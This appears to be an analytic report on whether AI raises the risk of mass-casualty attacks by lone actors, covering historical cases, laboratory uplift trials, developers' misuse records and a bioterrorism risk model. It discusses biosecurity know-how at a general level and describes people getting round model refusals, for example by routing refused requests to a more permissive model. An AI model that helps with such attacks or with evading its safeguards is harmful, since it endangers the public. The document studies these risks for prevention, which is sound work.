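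Attackers also favour methods they can manage. Between the September 11 attacks and 2019, nobody killed eight or more people in the United States with a bomb or a hijacked aircraft, despite dozens of attempts, while 23 mass shooters killed that many. So some people wanted to carry out more ambitious attacks, and were stopped mainly by the difficulty and by policing.

### Helpers, and what happens if AI replaces them

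Kelly gives two reasons why technology has not made lone killers more powerful. The first is that people are hard to kill, and killing more of them at once is more complex and takes more cooperation. The second is that cooperation creates resistance, because most people don't want to take part in a massacre.

He supports this with a ratio of deaths to participants. The atomic bombs killed between 100,000 and 400,000 people, but the Manhattan Project employed 130,000, or about one to three deaths per participant. The comparison is inconsistent because Kelly counts everyone who built the bombs but not the thousands who built the hijacked airliners. The aircraft that bombed Hiroshima had a crew of twelve, who killed at least 70,000 people, or about 6,000 each.

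His argument depends on how many people must knowingly agree to the killing. Boeing's workers never agreed to the September 11 attacks, and many people on the Manhattan Project didn't know what they were building. Once a powerful technology exists for other purposes, an attacker can use all the work that went into it without persuading any of the people who did that work.

Attackers who need willing helpers do face resistance from the people they try to recruit. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* describes RISE, a group in 1970s Chicago that wanted to wipe out humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few environmentally minded survivors. Recruits reported the plan to the authorities before the group could carry it out.

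Suppose, with invented numbers, that each helper has a 10 per cent chance of alerting the police. The chance that a plot stays secret is then 0.9 multiplied by itself once for each helper:

20 helpers: 0.9^20 ≈ 12 per cent

2 helpers: 0.9^2 = 81 per cent

If AI did the work of 18 of the 20 helpers, the plot would be nearly seven times as likely to stay secret. Kelly's first reason would fail, because killing thousands of people would still be complex but an attacker would no longer have to recruit anyone to do it. His second would still be true, since people would resist if asked, but the attacker would no longer have to ask them.

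AI safeguards could replace some of the resistance that attackers meet when they ask other people for help. Companies can train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and can also watch for those requests and report them. But an attacker who is refused by one model can try another, while someone who asks the wrong person for help may go to prison. AI also can't yet do all the physical work. Kelly doubts that anyone could make and test a deadly pathogen alone without killing themselves or their family, and better advice would only partly solve that problem.

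In the updated essay, Kelly accepts that AI might replace a villain's helpers, but replies that society will have the same AI and can use it "to identify, block, and prevent this kind of abuse". Defenders have far more money, computers and staff than a lone attacker, but they have to use them in time, and they often neglect simpler protections. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied the sequence of the 1918 flu, and notes that American law did not require them to screen orders.

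Equal access to AI also doesn't make attack and defence equally easy. Amodei is fairly hopeful about cyberattacks, where investment might let defenders keep up, but less hopeful about biology, because a pathogen spreads by itself while governments have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. In *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2026) adds that vaccines and drugs that work against naturally evolving pathogens "will fail miserably" against a competent attacker who can design around them. His warning applies best to skilled attackers, since an amateur would need AI to supply that competence too. Masks and clean air are also much harder to design around than a vaccine.

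### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

In two well-known cases, the attackers had both malice and scientific training. One was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with around 10,000 followers in Japan, several trained scientists and, by most estimates, hundreds of millions of dollars. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) write in *Existential Terrorism* that its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult must set off the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After the cult failed to win seats in parliament, it turned to violence and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device to cause earthquakes.

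Shoko Asahara, the leader of the cult Aum Shinrikyo, wanted to start a war that would end the world. On 20 March 1995, members of the cult released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 14 people, one of whom died of her injuries in 2020, and thousands needed treatment. The cult's earlier sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto had killed eight, so the two attacks killed 22 people in total.

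The cult fell short mainly because it was less competent than its resources suggest. Seiichi Endo, who led its biological work, had studied virology at Kyoto University. He tried to produce anthrax and Ebola, but Amodei notes that even he lacked the expertise and resources to succeed. The cult rushed the sarin attack to disrupt an expected police raid, using impure sarin and a crude method of release. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the original plan could have killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

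Aum's history supports Kelly's view that killing many people is difficult, but not his view that cooperation provokes enough resistance to prevent it. Asahara found chemists, doctors and engineers willing to help him, and his followers murdered some of the cult's opponents. A group that isolates its members and demands obedience can overcome much of the resistance that stopped RISE.

In the second case, in 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the army's biological defence laboratory, had sent them. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

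If Ivins was responsible, he had skills and materials that Aum lacked, yet fewer people died. One reason is that anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person. The sender also may not have wanted a massacre. The letters announced the anthrax or told the reader to take penicillin, which makes little sense for someone trying to kill as many people as possible. Aum, by contrast, wanted an apocalypse but wasn't skilled enough to cause one.

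Two cases are too few to show how often those traits coincide, and there are few others to study. Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple dozen biological attacks in history. With so few attacks, she said, it is hard to tell whether lack of knowledge or something else has kept people from using such weapons.

### Ability and motive, from Joy to Amodei

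The fear that technology will bring the two traits together is older than modern AI. Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, described it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in the magazine that Kelly had helped to start. Joy wrote that the weapons of the twentieth century had required rare materials, protected information or large organisations. He expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to require none of these, so that knowledge alone would be enough, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

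Joy thought engineered organisms and tiny robots differed from older weapons mainly because they could copy themselves. He also wrote that "we're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist", referring to Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with homemade bombs over 17 years.

Joy was at least too early. He wrote that such abuses were already within reach of individuals and small groups, but in the 26 years since, no individual has caused mass destruction with any of the three technologies. The self-copying robots he feared still do not exist. In biology, he underestimated how much practical skill is needed beyond published knowledge. Aum's scientists had already failed for lack of it.

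Amodei, who quotes Joy at length, thinks AI could close this gap. He imagines an AI model guiding an ordinary person through a still difficult biological process over weeks or months and helping when something goes wrong, as technical support does with a computer. Such help would give the disturbed loner in his argument the virologist's ability. Researchers have begun to test how far current models can provide it.

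Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict Amodei's claim that able people seldom want to kill. Most of the Sri Lankan bombers were educated and came from middle- or upper-class families. Amodei answers that when an attack takes a lot of ability, the people who succeed at it will be able, however few able people want to kill. He predicts that once attacks become easy, less able people will carry them out too, as they already do with school shootings. This is good reasoning about selection, but to confirm it, researchers would also have to count the people who wanted to attack and never managed to.

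Some evidence supports the objection that Amodei takes most seriously, that disturbed people may not choose such weapons or may lack the patience for them. Nearly every adult can drive, and the well-publicised attack in Nice showed how many people a lorry can kill. Yet Lankford and Silver count only one vehicle attack in the United States between 2001 and 2019 that killed eight or more people.

Trained biologists also seem to carry out mass-casualty attacks very rarely. Transformer reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine each year. People who graduated after 2001 account for at most about three million person-years up to 2026, and none of them is known to have carried out a mass-casualty biological attack. By the rule of three, their annual rate of attacks is probably below one per million. If only a tenth of them could carry out such an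 attack, the limit for that tenth is ten per million. They also have careers to lose, so neither figure should be applied to amateurs.

Attackers' impatience is a weaker protection, because some persist for years. Kaczynski kept up his campaign for 17 years, and Lankford and Silver find that the deadliest mass shooters often spend a long time planning. Amodei points out that ideological terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, also put in years of effort. But long preparation gives other people more chance to notice. The deadliest shooters planned at length, and people also reported more warning signs about them to the police.

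Amodei also observes that murderers follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the following decades, although no new technology explains the change. He suggests that killers copied one another. If so, the propensity to use a biological weapon might stay near zero for years and then rise quickly after one famous attack, so a long period without such attacks would be poor evidence about future risk.

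Many of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried less about novices than about people who already have some training, such as a resentful virologist with help from AI. Such a person may lack only one or two skills. Amodei accepts that AI could also let experts do more damage. But if experts are the main danger, AI would increase the number of attackers much less than his picture of the disturbed loner implies.

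### People who want mass death

Both sides of this argument depend on how many people would kill thousands or millions if they could. In *Agential Risks* (2016), the philosopher Émile Torres imagines that everyone on Earth has a button that would end humanity. Anyone who pressed it deliberately would have to want everyone else dead and be willing to die too. This rules out nearly all states and most terrorists. Torres's article *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could not have reunited Ireland by destroying humanity.

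Torres thinks that the people who might press a button to destroy the world include apocalyptic believers, extreme environmentalists, and negative utilitarians, who believe in minimising suffering, which on some versions of the theory means ending all life. Torres also includes people with no shared doctrine, among them some school shooters. The two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 hoped to rival the Oklahoma City bombing, which had killed 168 people. They killed 13. Their largest bombs, which failed to explode, could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. Torres believes the pair would have pressed the button, but nobody can know whether they hated the whole world as they hated their school.

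Extinction is also only the most extreme aim. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes it from the aims of killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation and starting an apocalyptic war. More people could hold these other aims, because they may expect to survive. Asahara wanted an apocalyptic war, and Kaczynski wanted to end industrial civilisation. The difference between hoping to kill everyone and hoping to kill a hundred million people hardly matters for estimating the danger from a new weapon.

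Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that among eight billion people, at least a few almost certainly want to exterminate humanity, out of despair, delusion or private beliefs. Everyone else is protected because causing such harm takes a group, and few ideologies could persuade a whole group to attempt it. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the ambitions of would-be exterminators have always far exceeded their abilities, and that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term. But this protection, like Kelly's, depends on the attacker needing other people.

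People with these beliefs do sometimes attack. In May 2025 a 25-year-old man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner 2025) reports that the bomber wanted to rid the planet of life and called himself a "promortalist", someone who believes living things are better off dying sooner. He injured four people and killed only himself, so he would look almost harmless in a database of terrorism deaths, although his stated aim was as extreme as any on record.

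Nobody seems to have counted the people who want mass death, even roughly. Researchers have collected manifestos and a few dozen historical cases, which show that the motive exists but not how common it is. Most people who hold such views never act, and an unknown number never write them down. The FBI has more than 250 investigations into 764, an online network that it classes as nihilistic extremism, but the network is known largely for exploiting children, so the number of investigations doesn't measure how many people want mass death. Bostrom's figure of more than one person in a million who would destroy civilisation is a guess.

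The number of would-be killers may also grow. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* argues that AI could create new motives for violence, even among people who never use it, by taking away jobs, weakening people's sense of meaning and seeming to threaten humanity. A calculation that accounts only for today's would-be killers gaining access to AI could therefore be too optimistic.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

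In 2017, Steven Pinker bet against the astronomer Martin Rees's prediction that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a ...". The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. Both the dead and people who needed hospital treatment counted as casualties, but victims of natural pandemics did not. They made the bet on the website Long Bets for a stake of $400, with the winnings going to charity.

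Rees and Pinker explain their reasoning in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Rees's nightmare is a deranged loner with biological expertise who doesn't care who becomes infected. He argues that the unpredictable spread of disease deters governments and terrorists with specific goals, but would not deter this person. Pinker replies that any extreme kind of event that has never happened before is unlikely. He adds that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and that only a small fraction of those have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous virus.

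In his last point, Pinker multiplies motive by ability, as Amodei does, but he treats the fraction of people with the necessary skills as small and stable. That was reasonable in 2017, but AI could greatly increase the fraction.

Covid-19 caused far more than a million casualties, so the bet came to depend on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. In January 2021 most experts thought it had passed naturally from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But neither man thought a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology could be dismissed, and they agreed to postpone the decision. By June 2021 they thought the bet might never be settled. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both, argues that Rees has won. The evidence was still disputed in August 2026, when Weissman (2026) challenged the standard account of the earliest cases. Under the Long Now Foundation's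 *The Rules of Long Bets*, the foundation picks the winner if the two can't agree, but there is no public sign of a settlement.

Neither result would reveal much about lone killers. If the virus came from animals, Pinker wins, but 18 years without such a disaster, from 2003 to 2020, are compatible with an annual chance as high as one in six. If it leaked, Rees wins because of a mistake by trained professionals rather than an attack. Accidents could still matter a great deal as dangerous abilities spread, because Schneier's arithmetic applies to them too. In Torres's example, if 500 peaceful people each have a 1 per cent chance per decade of setting off a catastrophe by mistake, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade is 99 per cent.

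## AI so far: laboratory trials and recorded misuse

Amodei's fear that AI could give a disturbed loner the ability of a virologist is partly testable. Researchers can set beginners a laboratory task, let half of them use AI, and compare the results. They call the difference uplift, meaning how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they had before.

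By 2025 there was reason to expect a lot of uplift. OpenAI's o3 model had beaten 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models (METR, 2026). But a model that answers questions well may still be little help to someone who has never grown cells in a laboratory.

### The Active Site trial

The largest public test of whether language models (the systems behind chatbots) help novices with laboratory biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Active Site randomly assigned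 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet.

Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff taught them safety and told them what to produce, but not how. Three core tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

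Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three tasks (6.6 per cent), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2 per cent). AI looked more useful for growing cells, where 69 per cent of its users succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear about 6 per cent of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was a little wider and statistically significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, though this is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

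After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have more than doubled the chance of success, made no difference, or lowered it by about a quarter.

The range is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The main result is compatible with AI raising the success rate from 6.6 per cent to about 17 per cent. It is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it does little to rule out a smaller effect.

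A real attacker's task would be harder than the trial in some ways and easier in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants do the tasks separately. But it limited them to 156 hours and forbade them to study at home. Many in the AI group also made poor use of the AI, and 40 per cent never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

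The results surprised most forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12 per cent of participants would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists were the furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent. After learning the results, the forecasters expected a success rate of about 7 per cent in the AI group if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, rising to 11 per cent by 2030.

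### Wrong advice as well as clumsy hands

Those later forecasts may be too low, because they came before anyone had worked out why the AI group failed. In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND published an analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on the DNA task, which begins with choices made at a computer.

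By the original count, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right pieces of DNA, but only 12 assembled them correctly. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had also ordered several wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 people made choices that could have worked, so many of the failures that had looked like poor lab work came from poor choices.

success rate by the original count = 12 / 56 ≈ 21 per cent

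success rate among people with workable choices = 12 / 29 ≈ 41 per cent

The higher figure probably overstates how well beginners in general would do, since the people who chose well may also have been more careful in the lab. But 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and if all of them had made workable choices and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. They would still have had to complete the other two tasks.

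Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025, and that they handle badly worded questions much better. The second improvement may matter more, because beginners often don't know what to ask. But better advice may not improve lab work by as much. In the 2025 trial, people who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells.

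### Newer trials

Nobody seems to have completed a newer laboratory trial of comparable size. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection, describes the company's laboratory trials as being at an early stage. Reflection's finished study was small and involved only planning on paper. The study compared the company's model with a rival, Kimi K3, and did not produce a statistically significant result.

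Trials done at a computer find much larger effects. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, and outscored experts without AI on three of four question sets. That ratio could describe a rise from 2 to 8 per cent or from 20 to 83 per cent, so it has to be read alongside the starting level. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not getting as much from the AI as they could have.

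Plans written with AI have improved too, but they still contain serious errors. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, describes a virology planning trial in which average scores ranged from 0.27 for people without AI to 0.68 for those using the strongest version of the Mythos Preview model. Mythos Preview users averaged 4.3 critical mistakes per plan, compared with 6.6 for users of an earlier model.

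*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 157 people, half of them with AI, that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Few differences between the groups were statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. If that difference is real, AI helps novices most, and they are the largest group of possible attackers. Half of the people with AI had requests refused, which slowed them down. The models in the Active Site trial had their filters off, so that trial shows what people could do if they got around a developer's safeguards or used a model that had none.

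These results go out of date quickly. Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, according to METR, where one of the trial's senior authors works. He proposes running such trials about twice a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, which he considers affordable, but it took four people more than a year.

### How much does tacit knowledge protect?

Much of the argument about these trials concerns tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain only by practice and find hard to put into words. If dangerous biology depends on it, advice from an AI will not be enough. In a paper for SecureBio, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that tacit knowledge is a weak defence, because the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn.

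| Skill | Time to learn, by SecureBio's estimate |
|---|---|
| Handling instruments and keeping work sterile | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Explaining a failure that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but they claim that the simplest ways to misuse biology don't require it and that ordinary laboratory skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and 7,500 students a year, some still at school, enter an international competition to engineer living things.

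However, students have teachers and classmates, and a secretive attacker may have neither. The Active Site trial is better evidence because its participants had no teacher. More than half of those with only the internet learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a mentor, and this supports SecureBio's position. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, even though they were given a laboratory and materials.

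People who think tacit knowledge still protects us emphasize judgement more than manual skill. Aum Shinrikyo failed even with a trained virologist. Tests of newer models also suggest that judgement matters. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model tended to produce optimistic plans and correct them only when someone objected. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of its errors, while those who didn't carried the errors forward. Anthropic scientists who tried to design a dangerous agent with the model's help found they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions.

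This protection depends on the AI making mistakes that a beginner can't spot, so it shrinks as models become more reliable. In the reanalysed DNA task, for example, a participant in 2025 needed some judgement to reject bad advice about which pieces to use, but a 2026 model would more often have given good advice. Practical skill is therefore probably a modest barrier. Expert judgement is probably a stronger one, but AI is weakening it at a rate nobody has measured. Anthropic does not know whether its recent models would significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use such weapons, but it applies safeguards as if they would.

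### What attackers have done with AI

While trials measure what volunteers can do, developers' records of misuse show what people with bad intentions have tried. The most detailed recent record is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table gives seven examples.

| Who acted | What AI added | Recorded result |
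|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Russian state | Rebuilt spying software automatically whenever security products detected it | Email stolen from at least eight organisations; more than 300,000 national identity records taken from one government body |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Searched for stolen passwords, broke into systems and copied data, in one case with almost no human work | More than a terabyte taken from one company; data of about 200 organisations taken through another |
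| A Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates | Looked for unknown software flaws around the clock | About 50 organisations targeted; student and citizen records taken |
| One French-speaking political activist | Ran teams of AI agents and built a search engine for stolen personal data | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets; people's political ties published |
| A Chinese app company | Played more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps | At least 25,000 people deceived in two weeks |
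| A weapons group in northern Yemen | Did the work of software engineers on missile guidance | One test firing, which apparently failed |
| Scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service (five cases) | Helped with tasks from editing to research design, on viruses and toxins | No known harm |

The biology cases are the closest to the subject of the trials and the hardest to interpret. The work could lead to vaccines and medicines as well as weapons, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. Several disguised their location, and one asked the model to keep descriptions of toxins in progress reports vague. Anthropic also reviewed thirty days of use by people linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most ordinary civilian science. These users were trained researchers, often with state support, unlike the disturbed loner Amodei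 describes.

In computer crime, one person can now do what used to take a team. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. By the following spring, the French-speaking activist was using AI agents in a similar way, alone and without paying, because the whole campaign ran on other people's stolen access to AI. Anyone can also download free software that organises AI agents for an attack. CyberScoop summarises Anthropic as concluding that state hackers have lost the skill advantage they once had over lone criminals.

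Clauset and Gleditsch expected human labour to limit the number of attacks, but it now limits hacking much less. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days by having AI agents repeat a method that had worked once. Humans still chose most of the targets and decided how to profit from them, and the methods were familiar, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched software. Automation did not determine how serious an attack was. Anthropic reports that a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

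These cases seem to conflict with the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, in which AI made little measurable difference. This is partly because attackers have moved from asking a model for advice to having it do the work. Schneier's distinction between the average person and the most extreme one also explains part of the difference. A trial measures an average over a few dozen volunteers, while a misuse report describes the most successful of an unknown number of attackers. If AI enabled one beginner in a thousand to carry out a serious attack, a group of 77 would have a 7 per cent chance of including such a person, but a million beginners would include about a thousand.

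No similar shift has happened in biology yet. A model can run commands on a victim's computer, but in most laboratories a person still has to handle the cells. Evidence from hacking is therefore a poor guide to how soon lone attackers could use pathogens.

### What the records miss

A developer can see only how people use its own models, and several people in Anthropic's report also used others. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a system for monitoring some 25 million phone SIM cards, but the finished system runs on locally installed models, so banning the account did not stop it. A service for biologists automatically used a more permissive competing model for requests that Claude would refuse. The Yemeni group had built simulation software that works offline. The better a company's safeguards are, the more likely the worst users are to have moved to tools it can't monitor.

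The number of banned accounts is also a poor measure of how many people attempt harm. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67.3 per cent of them had used AI to make malware or other tools for attacks. But one account in the biology cases served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and a Russian team developing attack drones had nine accounts and used only one for weapons. The total would also rise if Anthropic got better at detecting misuse.

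Harm is even harder to count than attempts, because Anthropic often cannot see what happens once an operation leaves the company's systems. One French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, but hardly anyone seems to have read them. For the dating apps, Anthropic knows how many people talked to the fake profiles but does not report how much money they lost.

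The records also do not show what would have happened without AI. ShinyHunters and Russian intelligence were stealing data long before language models could help them. Some break-ins went from first access to large-scale theft in a few hours, which suggests that AI helped a great deal, but there is no control group of the same hackers working without it. Outsiders can check only some of the details. Microsoft, for example, separately described the technique that the Russian group used to attack guests through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic also decides what to publish, and it has reasons to show both that misuse is serious and that its safeguards catch it.

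### Many small harms or a few large ones?

The record of computer crime and fraud so far seems to consist of many small and medium-sized harms and a few much bigger ones. The small cases include a chatbot for romance scams and an online shop for stolen payment cards, both described in Anthropic (2025). In a much bigger case, ShinyHunters affiliates got into an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Very large thefts are possible partly because many organisations depend on the same suppliers. For example, one break-in at a software company gave an attacker the data of thousands of its customers.

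Anthropic's misuse cases resemble a heavy-tailed distribution, but nobody could estimate an exponent from them. Clauset could fit a power law to wars because his list aims to include every war above a fixed size. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they aren't typical. The sample leaves out most small incidents, so it exaggerates the share of large ones. It also misses any large attack by people who used another company's model or ran their own.

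There is far too little data on deaths to see any pattern. None of the seven examples in the table includes a known death, and the most dangerous projects, the missiles in Yemen and the research on viruses, belonged to organised groups and professional scientists. We can learn little about amateurs from their restraint or failure. The people Anthropic caught mostly wanted money, secrets or political influence, and an attacker with those aims has little use for a pandemic. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible might ask a model only a few unremarkable questions, and would be easy to miss among millions of students.

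## From rates of violence to the risk of an AI-aided attack by one person

Estimating the probability of an AI-aided attack requires combining how many people could carry one out, how many of them would try, and what would happen next. Records of war, murder and terrorism don't give this probability directly, and neither do laboratory trials. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, estimates it for one kind of attack, in which a lone actor makes a virus and starts an epidemic. He counts up to five people as a lone actor, as long as no terrorist group or state directs them, and counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

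### The six numbers

Righetti multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths a year = people × laboratory success × operational success × propensity × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

The first three give the pool of capable people. He estimates them separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else who could afford the equipment. The arrows show what changes if AI passes two thresholds.

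| | Trained biologists | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would also overcome real-world obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
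| Average deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

AI passes the laboratory threshold if a randomised trial shows that science graduates are ten percentage points more likely to be able to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months with its help. The Active Site trial is evidence against a gain that large from the models of mid-2025, since people who used them completed the core tasks no more often than people who didn't. AI passes the planning threshold if it helps science graduates write an attack plan that expert judges score at 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

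The number of people is the best supported of the six. For biologists, Righetti starts with the roughly 2,600 relevant doctorates that American universities award each year. He multiplies by 16 to include earlier graduates, with a discount for outdated skills, by 0.6 for the share who could spend $10,000 to $100,000, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. That gives about 87,000, which he raises to 150,000, partly because a consulting firm's private figures were higher.

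Laboratory success is much less certain. The experts he interviewed ranged from those who thought a trained biologist would struggle with an unfamiliar virus to those who thought most novices could manage with online courses. His estimates rely on surveys and on an assumption about how long would-be attackers would persist. Of those who put in a month's work, he expects about a third to continue for three months and 8 per cent for a year, figures he checked against studies of diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. Most novices would therefore give up long before they had learned enough, so AI would have to speed up their learning a lot to make much difference. Gains on computer-based questions, such as those Zhang measured, can't be used directly in this estimate, because it concerns work with real cells.

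To estimate the chance of operational success, Righetti looked at how often people succeed at other difficult crimes. Individuals who sought biological agents obtained them in 10 of 48 recorded cases, and 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded. He then adjusted his estimate because anyone able to make a virus is probably more competent than the average criminal.

The estimated chance of an epidemic is the product of three guesses: 40 per cent that a known virus design could cause one, 50 per cent that the attacker picks that design, and 80 per cent that the virus then spreads. The result is 16 per cent, which he rounds up to 20. He withholds much of the reasoning because it could help an attacker. The estimated death toll is based on records of natural epidemics.

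### How past violence sets the propensity

Righetti uses the history of violence to estimate propensity, which he defines as the share of people who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus to cause an epidemic. Since nobody is known to have released such a virus, he compares several kinds of related behaviour.

One comparison uses terrorists who sought biological or similar weapons. A database that Rose Hadshar compiled for the project suggests that about two science graduates in recent decades might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one. Righetti converts this to a rate of 0.01 per million a year, though two cases among 20 million people over thirty years would give a rate nearer 0.003.

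Another estimate uses plots to kill American presidents, which he thinks may be about as common as attempts at epidemic terrorism. He gives their rate as 0.1 per million a year, which looks like a mistake. An appendix to the same paper reports 32 plots since the Second World War among an average of 175 million adults, which is one plot a year per 400 million adults, or 0.0025 per million. The higher figure seems to come from dividing the total of 32 plots by 400 million.

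Righetti also surveyed experts and forecasters. They gave far higher answers, between 1 and 100 per million for biologists, but he suspects that some misread the question. He settled on 0.3 per million for biologists, with a 90 per cent range from 0.03 to 3, and 0.03 per million for science graduates. The figure for biologists is compatible with the record of American biology doctorates, which suggests an upper limit of about one attack per million a year.

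The figures for the other two groups look high. If they apply to everyone in each group, science graduates would make about 18 serious attempts in thirty years, compared with the two or so in Hadshar's database, and everyone else would make about 60. The appendix also combines the evidence in a different way and gets one person in a billion, a thirtieth of the figure the model uses for science graduates.

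Righetti responds that records miss many attempts. Police have no duty to report every plot they foil, and some experts told him that the true number of people in the United States who intend to use the poison ricin is more than thirty times the number of public cases. Hidden attempts on that scale could close the gap, but nobody outside the security services can check whether there are that many.

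Rates of violence can also change quickly. *Going Viral*, an analysis of what Covid-19 meant for bioterrorism, concludes that the pandemic might draw apocalyptic cults and some extremists towards biological weapons but would put off most terrorist groups. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, so one decade's average can be off by a factor of three even for a common type of terrorism.

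### What the model estimates

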